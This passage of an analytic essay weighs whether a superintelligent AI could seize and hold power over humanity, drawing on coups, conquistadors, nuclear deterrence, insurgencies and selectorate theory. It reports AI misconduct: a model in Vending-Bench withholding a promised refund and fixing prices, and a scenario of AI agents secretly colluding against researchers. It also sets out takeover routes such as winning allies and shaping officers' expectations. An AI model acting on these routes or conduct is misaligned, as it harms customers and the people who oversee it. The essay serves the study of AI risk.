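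A more basic problem with the comparison is that a superintelligence would also surpass the best humans at judging character, negotiating and inspiring loyalty. The Swedish scores suggest that a machine with only a very high IQ might be a mediocre politician. They can't show how a machine that also had those other skills would do, because no person in the data was far above the human range in any of them.

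### Can AI pick the better venture?

Alan Turing expected a leader's job to be easy to automate. According to *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), he told a colleague in 1943 that he had no interest in building a powerful brain. He said a mediocre one, like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, would be enough to decide when to buy and sell.

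Csaszar and colleagues tested something close to this by asking AI models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects, all raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025, would raise the most. The models and people read the same anonymous 500-word summaries before the outcome was known, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. Each model judged every pair of projects twice, in both orders. Among the people, 346 managers judged three pairs each, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera without any technology.

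| Forecaster | Correlation with the real ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The last column shows the money raised by each forecaster's five favourites as a share of the amount the actual top five raised. By this measure the managers beat all three investors because they recognised the few big successes, although most of their ranking was close to guesswork. Even for a task this simple, the choice of score affects which forecasters appear better.

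The AI's lead over the best investor was large but not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.063). The researchers tested about twenty models and only three investors, so the top score among the models was more likely to be lucky. The investors were MBA students or recent graduates, and a veteran might have done better. On the other hand, the models were from 2025, and several beat every human forecaster. Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's alone.

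The study also provides rare direct evidence on whether greater intelligence helps. Across 19 models, those that scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult expert questions, tended to predict the ventures better. When a model scored one standard deviation above average on the exam, the correlation between its ranking and the real one was about 0.08 higher. Models that knew more facts, as measured by another test, did not do clearly better. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam explained only about a third of the variation, and Claude models came near the bottom despite strong scores elsewhere.

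Picking ventures from summaries is still a small part of strategy. The forecasters had no rivals reacting to their choices, saw the result within weeks, and didn't have to make any of the projects succeed.

### AI as a shopkeeper

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave models a simulated business to run in Vending-Bench. The model operates a vending machine, orders stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is the money it ends up with. In the first version, in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's results varied widely. In its worst run it misjudged when its deliveries would arrive, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. Some of Dörner's players had also stopped thinking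 clearly when things went wrong.

The scores then rose quickly. In a second version, which lasts a simulated year, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 three months later. Both were far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn. Opus 4.6 had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it behaved in ways that no shop owner should want. It made some of its money by promising a customer a refund that it never sent, and in a version with competitors it arranged to fix prices.

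A real shop proved harder to run than a simulated one. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let employees talk it into discounts. Unlike the simulated customers in Vending-Bench, who bought according to a formula, the employees enjoyed testing what they could get away with.

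By the end of 2025, newer models had mostly stopped the losses, though employees could still talk the AI into bad deals, including an onion futures contract that would have broken US law. The improvement is only weak evidence that greater intelligence helps, because Anthropic had also given the AI better software for tracking stock and costs, and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A less intelligent model might also have done much better with these changes.

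### When the goal is unclear

Even in the shop, everyone could see whether the business made money. Many office tasks have a similarly clear measure of success. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. AI developers can train a model on millions of tasks like these because a program can check the answers.

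Long plans are harder to learn from. Barak and Edelman point out that if each decision has some chance of leading to a dead end, the share of attempts that reach the end of a plan shrinks exponentially with its length, as it did with the agreements in Oakland. With a 1% risk at each step, only about 0.7% of 500-step attempts reach a result to learn from. A mayor also can't return to an earlier point in a plan and try something else, as a chess program can. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that developers could build realistic simulated markets, in which an AI can fail repeatedly without real losses. The AI could still learn the wrong lessons where the simulation is inaccurate.

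Other work has no agreed test until somebody decides what a good result would be. Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, list six steps in solving a complex problem, and defining the goal comes second, before gathering information. When an AI takes a test with a fixed score, the test's designers have already defined the goal for it.

A model could therefore score highly on fixed tests and still be poor at choosing what matters. If it settled for its first idea and never questioned its goal, it would resemble the weaker players in Lohhausen, who rarely questioned their own approach. Having experts grade open-ended work would be a better test. But if the experts largely agreed about what good work looks like, the test would still be tamer than a city's problems, where shopkeepers and parents would grade the same crime policy differently.

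### Beyond the human range

The studies of people can't settle how much a superintelligence would gain. Management skill might rise by 0.34 SD for every SD of intelligence, without limit. Or it might start rising at that rate but gradually level off, never getting more than 1 SD above average. For someone 2 SD above average in intelligence, the first rule predicts skill 0.68 SD above average and the second about 0.59, a difference too small for a typical study to detect among all the other reasons people vary. For a mind 10 SD above average in intelligence, if such a number means anything, the predictions would be 3.4 and 1.0.

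Games show that both patterns are possible. A bright child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence will play it better. In chess, machines came to play far better than the best humans, but nobody could have measured that gap in advance by comparing grandmasters with beginners. Running a town could be like either game, and the limit on performance could differ between parts of the job.

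Results from AI are more useful here because models can exceed the human range one task at a time. More capable models have generally done better at tasks with clear scores and quick results, such as choosing ventures or running a simulated shop, and some have outperformed the people they competed with. We should expect this to continue at least until models approach the best possible score, which in Vending-Bench was still about eight times higher than the best result of early 2026. Nobody can yet extrapolate in the same way to decisions that take decades to judge, or to contests against opponents who are also using AI.

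A better experiment would put a series of increasingly capable models in charge of a simulated town like Lohhausen, with the same vague goal and the same tools, and have several groups of people with different values grade each result. If all the grades rose with capability, greater intelligence would be improving the town for every group, but if they diverged, the models would be getting better at serving one group's idea of prosperity. An AI that wanted power for itself would judge results only by its own goal, although it would still have to work out which intermediate goals would bring it closer to power.

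## Does seizing power require solving wicked problems?

The wickedness objection assumes that taking or keeping power over humanity involves wicked problems. Rittel and Webber described ten properties of the wicked problems that public planners face, and several of these properties depend on the planner being accountable to the public. A mayor has to find out what residents want, deal with their disagreements and answer to them for mistakes. An AI that wanted control for its own purposes would not be accountable to anyone, but it would have to overcome people trying to stop it.

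### Governing and seizing power compared

The table applies each property to a mayor who wants less street crime and to an AI that wants control over people.

| Property | Mayor reducing street crime | AI seizing control |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | Residents disagree about what the problem is | The AI decides for itself what it wants |
| No stopping rule | The work never ends | It can stop once nobody is able to take control back |
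| Good or bad, never true or false | Each group judges by its own values | Only the AI's own goal counts |
| No final test | Effects continue for decades | There is a rough test: whose orders do soldiers and officials follow? |
| Every attempt counts | A bad policy leaves lasting damage | A failed attempt warns everyone and may be the last |
| No complete list of solutions | Someone may always have a better idea | The same is true, but one plan that works is enough |
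| Essentially unique | Another city's programme may fail here | No AI has ever done it, so there is no close precedent |
| Symptom of another problem | Crime may come from poverty, which has its own causes | The AI can exploit people's problems without curing them |
| Many possible explanations | The chosen explanation determines the remedy | The AI has to understand its opponents, but events soon expose its mistakes |
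| No right to be wrong | The mayor answers to the people a mistake harms | The AI answers to nobody, but a mistake may destroy it |

By this comparison, seizing power is partly wicked. Conflicting values mostly stop being a problem, because the AI doesn't need people to agree on what the public good is and doesn't have to wait for their consent. Success is also easier to recognise, since most people can see whose orders the army follows, while a mayor may never learn whether a crackdown did more good than harm. But this is only a rough test, because people who obey at first may rebel later.

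The difficulties of irreversible action remain, and may be worse. A city can try a curfew in one district first. An AI could simulate its plan or practise parts of it, but couldn't rehearse the whole plan against real governments. Its opponents would also adapt deliberately. Burglars respond to new patrols by moving to other streets, while a government under attack can change its laws, call on allies and shut down data centres.

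The two cases also differ in what Amodei calls "constraints from humans". He expects these constraints to slow down an aligned AI, which respects them, but this isn't evidence that they would slow down an unaligned AI as much.

A conqueror can also manage with imperfect solutions. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, considers the objection that computational complexity rules out world conquest, because planning it involves problems that no computer can solve efficiently. He replies that the same argument would prove that Hitler could never have supplied an army in North America. Finding the best supply routes is such a problem, but real armies use routes that are good enough.

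Turner's main results bear on wicked problems' lack of a definitive formulation. A mayor can't get far without deciding what the problem is, but an AI could have reason to gather power before it had worked out exactly what to do with it. If an AI can reach one outcome by letting people switch it off and three others only by continuing to run, and every ranking of the four is equally likely to be its goal, then its favourite requires it to keep running in three cases out of four. If 100 outcomes require it to keep running and one doesn't, the figure is 99%. Turner proves more general versions of this, in which most goals favour staying active and keeping options open.

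These theorems apply to ideal decision-makers and, in later versions, to broad classes of training methods. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that such results depend on the model, and that a trained system may not follow the best policy for its goal. Developers also don't pick goals at random. The theorems give a reason why power would be useful to many kinds of AI, but they don't establish how hard power is to get.

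### Does capability bring power?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability, roughly what a system can do, and power, roughly how much it can change the world. A model that could run an electricity grid perfectly has no power over the grid until an operator connects it. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and many jobs to increasingly involve working with AI and controlling it. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argued that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to exercise power in the real world.

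In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the Substack writer dkalish says the main disagreement is over whether a more capable model will also become more powerful. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume it will. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the step from capability to power as a separate matter, which institutions, incentives and regulation can influence.

A related argument holds that people would have many chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs it from public statements by several sceptics. According to this argument, people can decide not to build a dangerous system. If they do build one, it will depend on them for electricity and chips until the whole economy runs without human workers, so it would have reason to keep them alive. They can also refuse to give it weapons or switch it off.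 Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out, and would turn off the computers.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that chances to intervene after a superintelligence exists are unreliable, because it could use its abilities to gain power. By definition it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might earn money, win supporters and gain access that nobody had meant to give it. It would also expect people to try to switch it off. They think it is more promising to intervene in the decision whether to build it, but doubt that developers would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. None of the leading AI companies carried out the six-month pause requested in a 2023 open letter.

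The reply is right that power isn't fixed. People with little power have often used skill to get more, and an AI could do the same. But the reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which leaves open how far anyone could surpass the best human at persuasion. Even a brilliant negotiator can fail to persuade a bank to hand over its reserves.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, offers a way to set out the disagreement. It writes effective power as

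*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

where

- *c* is the system's cognitive capabilities
- *a* is its autonomy, meaning how far it can act without approval
- *r* is the resources it can use
- *d* is the authority people have delegated to it
- *k* is its coordination with other systems and people
- *η* is its surroundings, including the controls on it

The paper gives no formula for *F*, and the dispute is largely about what that formula would be. If the factors multiplied each other, an AI with no resources and no authority would have no power, however capable it was. If an AI could use its capability to obtain the other factors, starting with little of them would only delay it. The paper also points out that a system can have more power than its formal authority gives it, because it may have technical access beyond what it is allowed to use, or may influence the person who makes the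 decision.

Some AI systems would also start with considerable resources. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers the risks of the same kind of AI he described in his earlier essay. Its developers' computers could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could cooperate. Such a group is very different from Hoel's lone agent trying to subdue every nation, although all the copies might depend on the same few data centres.

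### What coups require

Coups are the best-documented attempts to seize power, and people of ordinary intelligence often succeed at them. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a country's leader. Of these, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They counted an attempt as a success if the plotters held power for at least seven days, which is too short a time to judge a crime policy.

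In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh uses interviews with people who took part in coups in Ghana to explain how coups succeed. He argues that a coup is a coordination problem among officers, rather than a battle or an election. Most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid a civil war, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, often by taking over the broadcasting station first. A public broadcast is useful because every officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too.

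A simple model makes the logic clearer. Suppose an officer loses *L* by ending up on the losing side. Let *v* be how much he prefers the coup to the government, with a negative number if he prefers the government, and let *p* be the chance he gives the coup of succeeding. He does better by joining if

*v* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*pL*

which simplifies to

*p* > 1/2 − *v*/(2*L*)

If *L* is 10 and *v* is −2, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance. Even if every officer felt this way about the government, the coup could still succeed if they all came to expect it to. The plotters only have to change what the officers expect of each other, without settling the disagreement about who should govern. A rumour can start a run on a sound bank in the same way.

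The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, even though the plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. In Singh's account, it failed because they did not make their victory look certain. They held a press conference at which their acting president's hands visibly shook, and Soviet television showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from atop a tank.

Coups are therefore good evidence that someone can take over a state without agreement on the public good or solutions to the state's social problems, but they are poor evidence about an AI's chances. Plotters usually act only when they think they can win, so a 50% success rate doesn't apply to an attempt chosen at random. They also start inside the state, and their rank affects their chances. In Singh's data, coups led by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and those led from lower ranks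 did much worse. An AI has no rank, and officers might doubt that their colleagues would obey it. AI has become very persuasive in text conversations, but nobody has tested whether it can change what soldiers expect each other to do in a crisis.

A coup also captures only one country. If an AI had to take over all nine nuclear-armed states, with an independent 50% chance in each, it would succeed in all nine about 0.2% of the time. The chances would probably not be independent, since taking one state would give the AI resources to take the next, while one visible attempt would alert the other eight.

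### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Conquest is a closer comparison in one respect, because conquerors often arrive as outsiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, uses three examples from the early 1500s to argue against the idea that an AI starting in a laboratory would need godlike technology to beat the rest of the world combined.

| Conqueror | Own force | What he took | What else helped |
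|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 soldiers when he landed in 1519 | The Aztec Empire | Local armies, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532 | The Inca Empire | A civil war, local allies, probably disease |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 Europeans | Major ports around the Indian Ocean | Better ships and guns, local allies |

Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and many soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Cortés's men were nearly wiped out several times. Kokotajlo sees conquest as mostly a diplomatic process, in which a conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like a better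 choice than the rival claimants. A small force wins one fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next.

One of historians' two main objections to stories about a few Europeans defeating empires is that disease helped the Europeans. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after its people had driven Cortés out, and killed the new emperor and a large part of the population before the final siege. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro's main expedition, and his death set off a war between his sons. Disease can't explain the Portuguese conquests, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases for centuries. But Afonso de Albuquerque took ports and left most of the interior alone, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden.

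The other objection is that local people did most of the fighting. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a handful of Spaniards conquered alone and stresses the part played by local peoples who were already hostile to each other. According to a comment on Kokotajlo's talk, local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. The city-state of Tlaxcala, for example, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and had its own reasons to join Cortés. The Spanish sources also need to be read with care because their writers were trying to present the conquest as a just war, as Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*.

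The importance of allies is evidence against the idea that a few conquerors were invincible, but it fits Kokotajlo's view of conquest as diplomacy. *Superintelligence Strategy* likens the overwhelming power of a country that alone had superintelligence to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. The role of allies complicates this comparison, because Cortés needed tens of thousands of them to overwhelm the Aztecs.

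One reader of the talk suggested thinking of conquest as spreading like an epidemic. Once an advantage is large enough to win most fights, how far the conqueror gets may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage. For example, an AI that started with a millionth of the world's power, doubled its share with every contest it won, and lost everything if beaten once would have to win 19 contests in a row to control more than half.

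| Chance of winning each contest | Chance of winning all 19 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 99% | 83% |

A gain in skill that looks modest in any one contest can greatly raise the chance of winning a whole series. Raising the chance of winning each contest from 80% to 99% makes overall success nearly 60 times as likely. If power really did grow this way, returns to intelligence could be much higher for conquest than for any single negotiation or battle.

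The model assumes that the contests don't get harder. In practice, states often unite against a power that grows too fast, as European states did against Napoleon, and the remaining opponents would learn more about what they faced after each victory. The model also treats defeat as too final, since Cortés lost hundreds of men when he fled the Aztec capital and came back the next year. An AI's starting position matters less than whether its chances would rise with its resources or fall as people became alarmed, and these three conquests can't settle which would happen.

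The three cases are also weak evidence about intelligence. Kokotajlo credits technology and tactics, and there is no reason to think the Spanish were cleverer than the Aztecs. Several other expeditions to the Americas found no empire and starved, so the ones people remember were lucky as well as skilful. The Aztecs had never met an enemy like Cortés, whereas people have written about hostile machines for over a century. The cases support a narrower claim, that a conqueror can begin with far less power than its opponents if they are divided and some of them will join it.

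### Opponents with AI of their own

People facing a hostile AI would have other AI systems to help them, whereas the Aztecs had no Spaniards on their side. Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but argue that people would lose control only if AI systems with long-term goals were also the only powerful ones in several key fields. Otherwise people could use systems with short-term goals, such as writing a secure program or checking a design, and the hostile AI would have to beat people and those systems together.

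They give two reasons to expect useful short-term systems. Researchers may be able to extract the useful parts of an AI with long-term goals and leave the goals behind. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, so a simple system could verify the work of a cleverer one. They would like people to use AI to produce provably secure software, which would also protect against human criminals.

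Chess is an awkward example for Barak and Edelman. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. They note that there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero raised the standard of computer chess, presumably because the human partner would no longer add anything. They think real-world strategy is different because it is much less predictable.

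A reader of their essay objected that an AI needs a large advantage in only one kind of plan, so the authors would have to rule out every kind. For example, if an AI had an independent 5% chance of gaining a decisive lead in each of 20 fields, it would gain at least one such lead about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). But capable AI on the human side would lower the chance in each field. A large lead in one field also doesn't guarantee control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe in those years. The American arsenal was small at first, and the government was unwilling to start another war to exploit its monopoly.

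Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest when people have AI that they can trust and that is nearly as good as the hostile system. The contest would then depend largely on resources, and people start with nearly all of them. The argument is weaker if the hostile AI is far ahead of everything else, or if the defenders' systems share its aims. Turner describes a scenario in which several AI agents, trained together, secretly cooperate against the researchers who built them. Adding more AI to the human side would not help in that case.

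An AI would also need what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources, revise plans and recover when the first attempt fails. A system that can prove theorems may still be poor at judging when an ally is about to change sides.

There is some evidence from games that AI can learn to deal with rivals. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe and negotiate privately for support. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Diplomacy players adapt to each other and break promises, but the map is known, the rules are fixed and there is a clear winner. Cicero could also learn from thousands of earlier games. Its results are evidence against the idea that machines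 are inherently unable to deal with rivals, but they provide little evidence about how an AI would do against opponents who can change the rules or shut it down.

An AI without strategic competence could still cause a disaster, for example by setting off a chain of failures with a single action, but that wouldn't put it in control.

### Could a superintelligence overcome nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to dominating the world by force, because a state that is losing a war can still destroy its enemy's cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Only a state with a "strategic monopoly" would have a decisive strategic advantage, because it could make those weapons useless and do as it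 liked.

The paper also applies Rittel and Webber's terms to military problems. It classes drone design as tame. Its examples of wicked problems are securing supply chains, reorganising armed forces to use AI, keeping meaningful human control over command, signalling intentions to a rival, and deciding what counts as an unacceptable escalation. Greater intelligence might speed up drone design far more than work on the wicked problems. But an AI seizing power for itself would have no reason to keep humans in command, so at least one of these wicked problems exists only for governments.

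*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what superintelligence would have to do to give a state a decisive military advantage. It would have to produce a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual improvements, and undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even then, rivals who saw the leap coming might attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman take these conditions from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They argue that the same conditions would make a race extremely dangerous, but they don't argue that the conditions will hold.

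Simple arithmetic suggests why the nuclear condition is so demanding. Suppose a state has 1,500 warheads ready for use, roughly as many as the United States or Russia deploys, and an attacker can stop each one with an independent probability of 99%. About 15 would still get through. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.993% for each. In reality the failures would be linked, because one breakthrough might disable a whole class of weapons and one wrong assumption might leave all of them working. The attacker could not run a full test to find out which, so the attempt would count in Rittel and Webber's sense.

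People who think superintelligence could overcome deterrence reply that it would invent technologies no one has thought of, and *Superintelligence Strategy* includes such "unknown unknowns" among its possibilities. Nobody can rule this out or confidently estimate how likely it is. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect AI to cause human extinction by default, yet they list turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage among the difficult challenges for a national AI project. Their roughly 400 open research questions include how a country might do it.

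The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter a state that wants to dominate the world, because the state also wants to keep its own cities. An AI might not care about cities, and if its copies ran in many countries, a government would have trouble deciding where to retaliate. But a nuclear war could still destroy the AI while it depended on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. Deterrence might therefore restrain an AI until it could maintain its own hardware, and be much less effective afterwards.

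Nuclear deterrence also protects a state mainly against attack from outside. In October 1999, about seventeen months after Pakistan's first nuclear tests, the army chief Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected government with almost no bloodshed. The country's nuclear weapons were no obstacle, because the army taking over also guarded them. An AI that gained control through a government's own institutions would not have to defeat that government's arsenal, but it would need the people in those institutions to follow its instructions.

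## Does holding power require solving wicked problems?

Taking control of a country can be much easier than keeping it. In 2003 the United States and its allies took Baghdad within three weeks of invading Iraq, but American troops stayed for more than eight years and spent much of that time fighting insurgents. Cases like this, in which a strong state defeated an army but failed to control the population, are the best historical evidence for the wickedness objection. An AI that had won a coup or a conquest might face the same problem.

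### Why strong states lose to weak ones

*How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, examines about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger. He measures power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the stronger side's figure because great powers have other commitments. He counts a war if the stronger side is still at least five times as powerful. Stronger sides won 71.5% of these wars, but their success rate fell steadily over time.

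| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

In an earlier article with the same title, Arreguín-Toft (2001) attributed the defeats to strategy. A weak army that fights in the open usually loses quickly. Guerrillas avoid battle and try to prolong the war until the enemy gives up. When both sides fought openly, or when the stronger side answered guerrillas with systematic attacks on civilians, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When one side fought openly and the other did not, the weaker side won 63% of the time. The weaker side's wins include stalemates and unfinished wars, which the article counts as defeats for the stronger side.

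Mismatched strategies became more common, rising from 5.9% of cases before 1850 to 22.2% after 1950, but this explains only a little of the fall in the stronger side's share of victories. At Arreguín-Toft's average success rates, the change in strategies would lower that share from about 74% to 67%, a fall of some 6 points, while the actual fall was 39 points. Other things must have changed too, and he discusses several candidates, including nationalism, the spread of modern weapons and superpower support for the weaker side.

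Occupations that follow a victory also fail more often than they succeed. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) judged 24 completed occupations since the Napoleonic Wars by whether they protected the occupier's interests in the long run at a reasonable cost. He counted seven successes, four mixed results and 13 failures. Six of the seven successes date from the end of the Second World War. An occupation usually needs years to succeed, but the longer it lasts, the more the population resents it and the more the occupier wants to leave.

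Edelstein finds that an occupation is more likely to succeed when the population thinks it needs the occupier's help, both sides fear the same outside enemy, and the occupier can credibly promise to leave. West Germany and Japan met all three conditions after 1945. An AI that meant to keep control for good could not honestly promise to leave, and if it already ruled the whole world, there would be no outside enemy to fear.

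But Edelstein includes only occupations that the occupier intended to end. He leaves out colonies, annexed territory and Soviet control of Eastern Europe, which are closer to what an AI seeking permanent power would attempt. The Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe for more than forty years, despite uprisings in East Germany and Hungary. Its control eventually collapsed, as did most colonial empires, so foreign rule without consent can last for decades but has rarely been permanent.

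### Which of these limits would apply to an AI?

Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people who will feed them, warn them and replace their losses. Mao Zedong compared the fighters to fish and the people to the sea. Arreguín-Toft mentions "making the sea transparent" as one way to beat them, and an AI that could read messages, track phones and recognise faces might come close to that.

Even very accurate surveillance produces many errors when it is used to find a few people among millions. Suppose a country of ten million contains 10,000 insurgents, and an AI classifies everyone correctly 99% of the time. It would identify 9,900 insurgents but also accuse 99,900 innocent people, so only about 9% of those accused would be insurgents. Arresting them all would probably create new insurgents. At 99.9% accuracy, half of those accused would be insurgents. Greater intelligence could improve these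 figures a great deal, but only if the AI had the relevant data, and people can withhold it. Osama bin Laden avoided capture for almost ten years after September 2001, partly by living in a house without a phone or internet connection and sending messages by courier.

Poor local knowledge would be less of a handicap for an AI than it was for American soldiers in Vietnam, who typically served for a year and rarely spoke Vietnamese. An AI could speak every language and remember every conversation. But it would still depend on what people chose to tell it, and frightened villagers may lie.

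Limited will to fight would probably constrain an AI even less. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued that they lost because North Vietnam was fighting for its survival and the United States wasn't, so the American public eventually forced a withdrawal. An AI would have no voters to satisfy, and it might be fighting for its own survival.

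An AI that didn't care about people would also lack the restraint that guerrillas rely on. In 1900 the commanders of the Boers, Dutch-speaking settlers fighting the British in South Africa, narrowly decided to keep fighting as guerrillas, partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps, and the Boers surrendered in 1902. Russian troops cut down most of Chechnya's forests to deny local fighters cover.

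Cruelty doesn't reliably suppress resistance, though. Soviet forces killed hundreds of thousands of Afghan civilians in the 1980s and still withdrew in 1989, partly because the United States and Pakistan had armed the guerrillas. A world government run by an AI would have no foreign governments arming its rebels. But if it used human soldiers, some might refuse to fire, and if it needed the population's labour, killing people would leave it with fewer workers.

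### How bad rulers survive

Many rulers have stayed in power without solving their countries' problems. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for 32 years while its economy fell apart, and the Kim family kept control of North Korea through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. An account of how this can happen comes from Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. Their selectorate theory describes any political system with two numbers:

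- *S*, the selectorate: everyone with a say in choosing the leader
- *W*, the winning coalition: the smallest number of these people whose support keeps the leader in office

Both are large in a democracy, but in a military dictatorship *W* may be a few dozen generals. Suppose a ruler has $1,000 and can spend it on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth $20 to each person in the country. If the coalition has ten members, the ruler can instead give each of them $100, which they would prefer to the water. If it has 100 members, each would get only $10, so they would prefer the water. With fewer than 50 supporters, bribery is the better way to stay in power, even if the country badly needs the water.

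A small coalition is also cheap to keep loyal if its members are easy to replace. A rival can promise them more money, but after winning may pick a different coalition and drop them. In a simplified version of the model in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, with payments to supporters and no public goods, the least a ruler must pay each supporter per year is

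*z* = (1 − *δ*)(*R*/*W*) / (1 − *δW*/*S*)

where *R* is the yearly budget and *δ* is how much people value next year's money compared with this year's. With a budget of $1,000, ten supporters and *δ* = 0.9, the results are:

| People eligible for the coalition | Payment to each supporter | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | $899 |
| 20 | $18 | $818 |
| 11 | $55 | $450 |

Supporters can therefore demand much more when they are hard for the ruler to replace. This would matter to an AI that depended on a small group of specialists. An AI might also find it harder than a human dictator to keep supporters loyal with promises, because they might expect it to replace them with machines as soon as it could.

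The theory's statistical support is weaker than it first appeared. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) found that the original tests had not properly separated coalition size from other features of democracy. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of 70 published results either lost statistical significance or reversed direction. The theory's creators replied with new tests the same year. Coalition size may therefore explain less about good government than originally claimed. But the claim that matters for takeover is only that a ruler can neglect most people and stay in power, and careers like Mobutu's are enough to establish that.

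How rulers treat their people also depends on where their revenue comes from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a ruler who taxes workers has a reason to keep them healthy, informed and free to move around, because such workers produce more. But freedom of speech and assembly also help people organise a revolt. A ruler with oil or foreign aid can suppress these freedoms without losing that income, and in their data, governments with such income tended to become more authoritarian when revolution threatened. An AI with its own automated factories would need taxpayers even less.

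### Could an AI in power run an economy?

A ruler still needs food, electricity and weapons. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority could plan their production. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialism would make rational planning impossible. A planner choosing between steel and concrete for a bridge wants to use whichever is less valuable elsewhere. Mises thought that if the state owned every steelworks and quarry, nobody would trade them, so there would be no market prices to show their value.

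In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything left over, and repeat until supply met demand. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that the board would still lack the knowledge it needed. According to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), Hayek held that this knowledge is spread across society in incomplete and often contradictory fragments, many of which change too fast for anyone to collect and use.

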